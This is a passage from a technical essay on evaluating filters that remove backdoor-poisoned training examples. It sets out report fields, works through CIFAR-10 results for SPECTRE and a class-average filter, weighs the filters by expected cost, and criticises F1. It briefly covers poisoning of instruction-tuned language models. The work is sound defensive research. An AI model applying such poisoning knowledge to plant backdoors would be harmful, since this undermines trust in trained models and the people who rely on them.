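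The survey's own experiments show why these omissions matter. On CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisons, the defence AIBD cut attack success to 0.0%, but the resulting networks averaged 3.5% clean accuracy. When the data had no poisons, networks trained after Meta-Sift averaged 12.6%, compared with 82.4% for the best of the 13 defences. On the much larger ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift was the only defence that both stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high, at roughly 66% to 80%.

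Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations and add a list of guidelines. These apply most directly to filters:

- Report accuracy with the defence in place on data that contains no backdoor.
- Report running time next to that of ordinary training on the same hardware.
- Repeat each experiment and give the spread as well as the average.
- Test on datasets of different difficulty, and against attacks that range from simple ones to an attacker who knows the defence.
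- Compare defences at their default settings, or tune each one with the same effort.

None of the eleven recommendations covers the loss of clean data or the base rate of the test. Han and colleagues argue for reporting how much clean data a filter deletes. They describe three conflicting goals (stopping the attack, keeping the model accurate and deleting little data) and report removal counts next to attack success throughout.

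### The fields of a full report

A full report starts with the number of clean and poisoned examples the filter scored. A percentage alone is not enough, because the success of many attacks depends on the number of poisons. The scored data can also differ from the training data. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a paper on backdoors in spiking neural networks (whose units communicate in discrete pulses), describes an attack with 592 poisons at a rate of 10%. To test two filters, the researchers kept all 592 poisons but only 3,000 clean examples, which raised the rate to about 16.5%. They computed the detection rates and one filter's removal budget at this higher rate. Readers can correct for the change only because the researchers stated the counts.

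The next field is the rule that sets the cutoff, with everything the researchers had to know to apply it. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, treat the threshold as part of the system under test. They reject measures that require choosing the threshold on the test data, such as the FPR at a fixed recall, because nobody can do that in practice. Dey and Islam's comparison of filters at 90% recall uses this kind of measure, so a report that includes such a comparison also needs the result at a cutoff a defender could set. For the same reason, researchers should tune settings such as the number of neighbours on data they don't use for the final results.

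Recall and the FPR need confidence intervals, which can be too narrow if they are computed as though each example were independent. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, SAGE caught an average of 126 of 250 poisons. If it caught each poison independently, recall would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, but Han and colleagues measured 15 points over 20 poisoned datasets. The poisons in one dataset are built for the same target by the same method, so a filter may catch or miss many of them together. Repeating the attack therefore gives a better interval than counting poisons in a single dataset.

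The report should have a separate field for the number of clean examples deleted. This number follows from the FPR and the size of the dataset, but it tells the reader how much good data the defender loses. In the Tiny ImageNet test, EPIC deleted 40,036 images, of which about 87 were poisons. Attack success stayed at 30%, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%. SAGE deleted 187 images, cut attack success to 10% and left accuracy at 61.7%. If the data comes from several collections, the report should give the deletions for each one.

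Precision measured on the test set is of little use to a defender whose data is cleaner than the test set. The report should also give precision at lower base rates, such as 0.1% and 0.01%, which can be calculated from recall, the FPR and the formula given earlier. Where possible, the FPR should be measured on clean data.

An evaluation should report the attack's success rate for models trained on the unfiltered data, on the filtered data and on clean data alone. One test in *TraceGuard* shows why the unfiltered rate matters. The filter caught every poison from the CorruptEncoder attack, but the attack had succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a filter. The paper calls this test a control, but someone who saw only the rate after filtering would count it as a success for the filter. Abad and colleagues found that many papers leave out the attack's success rate without a defence.

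Measuring utility requires the same three models and a fourth, trained after randomly deleting as much data as the filter removed. For language models, *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of poisoning tests for instruction-tuned models, offers a workable measure. It compared 12 poisoned models with the original versions on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. The average absolute difference was 1.0 point, and the largest was 3.4. A filter's report should keep the sign of each difference, because absolute values would hide whether the filter helped or harmed the model. *PoisonForge* also measured how often the planted behaviour spilled over into ordinary tasks, which is a useful check when some poisons survive filtering.

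Finally, a report should give the number of examples the filter deletes from poison-free data, its results against an attacker who knows the filter, and how much compute it uses. On the 3,401 examples of WebQA, Zhao and colleagues measured 99 seconds for GradSentry, 194 for GraCeFul and 257 for CUBE. These times are short, but at GradSentry's 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, 10 million examples would take between two and six days on similar hardware. The running time of clustering filters may grow faster than the dataset. Three of the defences that Abad and colleagues ran did not finish within 10 hours, and a report should list such failures.

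### SPECTRE and the class-average filter

Dey and Islam's retraining results fill many of these fields for SPECTRE and for the trimmed class-average filter, which is their prototype audit. Both filters scored 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker had changed the labels of 1,500 of them. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. The class-average filter deleted the images it scored highest, and the number it deleted was the number that neighbour disagreement flags at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

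Figures in italics are calculated from the published counts. Attack success and accuracy, with and without a filter, are averages over three training runs and are given with standard deviations.

| Field | Trucks as deer: SPECTRE | Trucks as deer: class average | Dogs as cats: SPECTRE | Dogs as cats: class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | 10,000 | 2,981 | 10,000 | 2,728 |
| Recall | *96.3%* | *90% to 100%* | *84.9% or less* | *43% to 90%* |
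| Clean images deleted | 8,555 | *1,481 to 1,631* | *8,726 or more* | *1,378 to 2,082* |
| FPR | *17.6%* | *3.1% to 3.4%* | *18.0% or more* | *2.8% to 4.3%* |
| Precision in the test (3% poisons) | *14.5%* | *45% to 50%* | *12.7% or less* | *24% to 49%* |
| Precision at 0.1% | *0.54%* | *2.6% to 3.2%* | *0.47% or less* | *1.0% to 3.1%* |
| Precision at 0.01% | *0.05%* | *0.27% to 0.33%* | *0.05% or less* | *0.10% to 0.32%* |
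| Attack success, no filter | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 94.7% ± 0.4 | 94.7% ± 0.4 |
| Attack success, filtered | 1.0% ± 0.5 | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 51.3% ± 0.9 | 24.3% ± 2.5 |
| Attack success, clean-trained | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Accuracy, no filter | 89.5% ± 0.4 | 89.5% ± 0.4 | 89.3% ± 0.3 | 89.3% ± 0.3 |
| Accuracy, filtered | 90.9% ± 0.2 | 92.2% ± 0.1 | 89.1% ± 0.3 | 91.9% ± 0.2 |
| Accuracy, clean-trained | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
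| Accuracy, random deletion | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Deleted from poison-free data | *10,000* | empty | *10,000* | empty |
| Compute, in training runs | 2.00 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 1.08 |

The ranges are inferred from results at other cutoffs. On the dog data, the class-average filter had to delete 3,432 images to reach 90% recall, of which 1,350 were poisons and 2,082 were clean. When it deleted only 2,728 images, it therefore caught fewer than 1,350 poisons and deleted at most 2,082 clean images. Reporting recall at the cutoff used for retraining would have made the ranges unnecessary.

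The class-average filter is ahead in nearly every filled row on both datasets, and the published figures don't show SPECTRE clearly ahead in any. However, SPECTRE's deletion share depends partly on oracle information. On the truck data, 20% is the share that took it past 90% recall, which a defender couldn't have known without the poison labels. On the dog data, the same share left half of the attack in place.

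The random-deletion row is empty, which limits what we can conclude about accuracy. On the truck data, SPECTRE's model was 1.5 points more accurate than the unfiltered model but 1.6 points less accurate than the one trained on clean data. Losing a fifth of the dataset would probably lower accuracy by itself. Without the random-deletion control, we can't tell how much of the 1.6-point gap came from which images SPECTRE removed.

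The empty cells for poison-free data are less worrying. Judging by its published recall, neighbour disagreement, which set the class-average filter's deletion budget, wrongly flagged about 1,600 to 1,700 images on these two datasets. It would probably flag a similar number on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 10,000 for SPECTRE.

The ranking could change if each filter were tested against an attacker who knows the filter. Dey and Islam ran this test on their own kind of filter, with the poor results described earlier, but did not run it on SPECTRE.

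### Choosing when no filter wins on every field

A defender can rule out any filter that another one beats on every reported field. Choosing among the rest is harder, as in Han and colleagues' test of filters against the Narcissus attack, which poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images without changing their labels. The test included two filters not yet described here. Confusion Training trains a network on the suspect data mixed with deliberately mislabelled clean images, so that the network fits the poisons but not the clean examples. FLARE clusters examples by abnormal activity across all of a network's layers.

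| Filter | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 92.8% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 90.5% |
| Confusion Training | 9.9% | 91.5% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 90.2% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 53.6% |

A plot makes the choice easier to see. Each filter is a point, with the accuracy lost or the number of clean examples deleted on the horizontal axis and the residual attack success on the vertical axis. A filter can be ruled out if another lies below it and to its left. Here activation clustering rules out FLARE, and Confusion Training rules out SPECTRE, because each does better on both measures. A filter with an adjustable threshold forms a curve, and each threshold plotted requires retraining a model. Dey and Islam plotted recall instead of attack success, which takes less computation, but recall is a poor guide to how much of an attack survives.

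A defender can choose among the remaining filters by setting the highest attack success rate they will tolerate and picking the filter that gives the most accurate model below that limit. With a limit of 15%, that filter is SAGE. With 10%, it is Confusion Training, which only just qualifies, and with 5%, it is activation clustering.

The other way is to put a price on each kind of damage:

expected cost = p × h × (attack success − clean-trained attack success) + utility lost

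Here p is the probability that the dataset contains such an attack, and h is the number of points of utility the defender would give up to cut attack success by one point if the attack were certain to be present. With h = 10, for example, a backdoor that always works is as bad as losing 1,000 points of accuracy, about ten times as bad as a model that gets everything wrong.

In the Narcissus test, if accuracy loss is measured relative to the unfiltered model, the option with the lowest expected loss depends only on the product p × h. It is no filter below about 0.03, SAGE between 0.03 and 0.29, and activation clustering above 0.29. A defender with h = 10 should therefore use no filter if they expect an attack in one dataset in a thousand, SAGE at one in a hundred, and activation clustering at one in ten. Confusion Training never has the lowest expected loss, although no other filter beats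 it on both measures, so a defender who sets a limit on one measure may choose a different filter from one who minimizes expected loss.

The calculation assumes that filtering reduces accuracy by the same amount whether or not there is an attack. If the evaluator has measured the accuracy loss in both cases, the last term should be p × (loss with the attack) + (1 − p) × (loss without it). For a filter like GraCeFul, which discarded nearly half of one clean dataset, the second part would make up most of this term.

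If retraining is too expensive, the defender can weight each kind of filter error by the harm it does. Ferrer and colleagues recommend this for classification in general, along with a comparison against the best system that ignores its input. For a filter, that baseline is usually to keep everything. In the earlier example, with 250 poisons among 10 million examples, 95% recall and a 1% FPR, the filter removes about 238 poisons and 100,000 clean examples. It therefore beats no filter only if a surviving poison does more than about 420 times as much harm as the loss of a clean example. This calculation gives every missed poison the same weight, although the first few usually have almost no effect and those on the steep part of the curve do most of the damage.

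### Why one combined score hides the choice

F1 also gives fixed weights to the two kinds of error. For a given number of poisons caught, a missed poison lowers it as much as a deleted clean example. On WebQA with rare-word triggers, the results of Zhao and colleagues imply that GraCeFul missed 39 of 340 poisons and deleted no clean examples, while GradSentry missed none and deleted about 271 clean examples. GraCeFul's F1 was 93.9% and GradSentry's was 71.5%. Yet attack success was 0.00% after both filters, and model accuracy was 39.4% after GraCeFul and 39.7% after GradSentry.

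GraCeFul has a much higher F1 score than GradSentry, so a defender who had only the F1 scores would choose it. GradSentry is the better choice for a defender who thinks missing a poisoned example is more than seven times as bad as losing a clean one. The trained models hardly differ on this dataset, so a defender who compared them would choose on other grounds, such as running time or losses on clean data.

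*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, defends maximising F1 as a pragmatic way to set a threshold when the impact of the different errors is unknown, though it adds that the right choice depends on the trade-off in the application. Ferrer and colleagues advise against using any F-score. For filters I think they are right, because F1's equal weights are themselves an assumption about the errors, and an unlikely one when a dataset has millions of clean examples and a few hundred poisons. An evaluator who doesn't know the weights can report the range of weights for which each filter has the lowest weighted error, as with the Narcissus results.

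AUROC also weights errors implicitly. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) collects several interpretations of it, one of which is an average of cost-weighted error over a range of base rates. This interpretation holds if the scores are accurate probabilities, which most suspicion scores are not. Even when it holds, the average includes many base rates that a particular defender will never face.

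### A minimum version

A full report on one filter and one attack needs four kinds of trained model. With three runs of each, that makes 12 runs, or about 11 hours for the small image network that Dey and Islam trained. Each further filter adds six runs, because the unfiltered and clean-trained models can be reused. Computing time is still the obvious objection to reporting all this, because large studies can need a lot of it. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for their 2,798 successful runs, and with failed runs and preparation they used up the annual allocation of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

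Most of the fields don't need these runs, however. The detection figures take one scoring pass, and precision at other base rates is arithmetic. A minimum version could contain:

1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples that the filter deleted and kept, at a cutoff set without the poison labels. Readers can calculate recall, the FPR and precision at any base rate from these.
2. The number of examples the filter deletes from a clean version of the same dataset.
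3. Attack success and utility for five trained models, of which three use the filtered data, one the unfiltered data and one only clean data.
4. The running time of the filter and of one ordinary training run.

Training the five models would take under five hours on the small image network. Three of them use the filtered data because attack success after a defence is usually the least stable figure. When Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, clean accuracy stayed steady for most defences, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. The random-deletion model is needed only if the filtered models are less useful than the clean-trained one by more than the spread between runs. Both filters in the table meet that condition, though SPECTRE's shortfall is about five times the other filter's.

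If even five runs are too many, as they may be for a large language model, the evaluator can use a small stand-in model like the ones described in the previous section. Abad and colleagues also propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't have to rerun every older defence for each new paper.

Publishing each example's suspicion score with its poison label lets anyone work out the filter's results at any threshold. The scores for 10 million examples would take up only about 40 megabytes. Dey and Islam released their code and metrics but not the score for each example.
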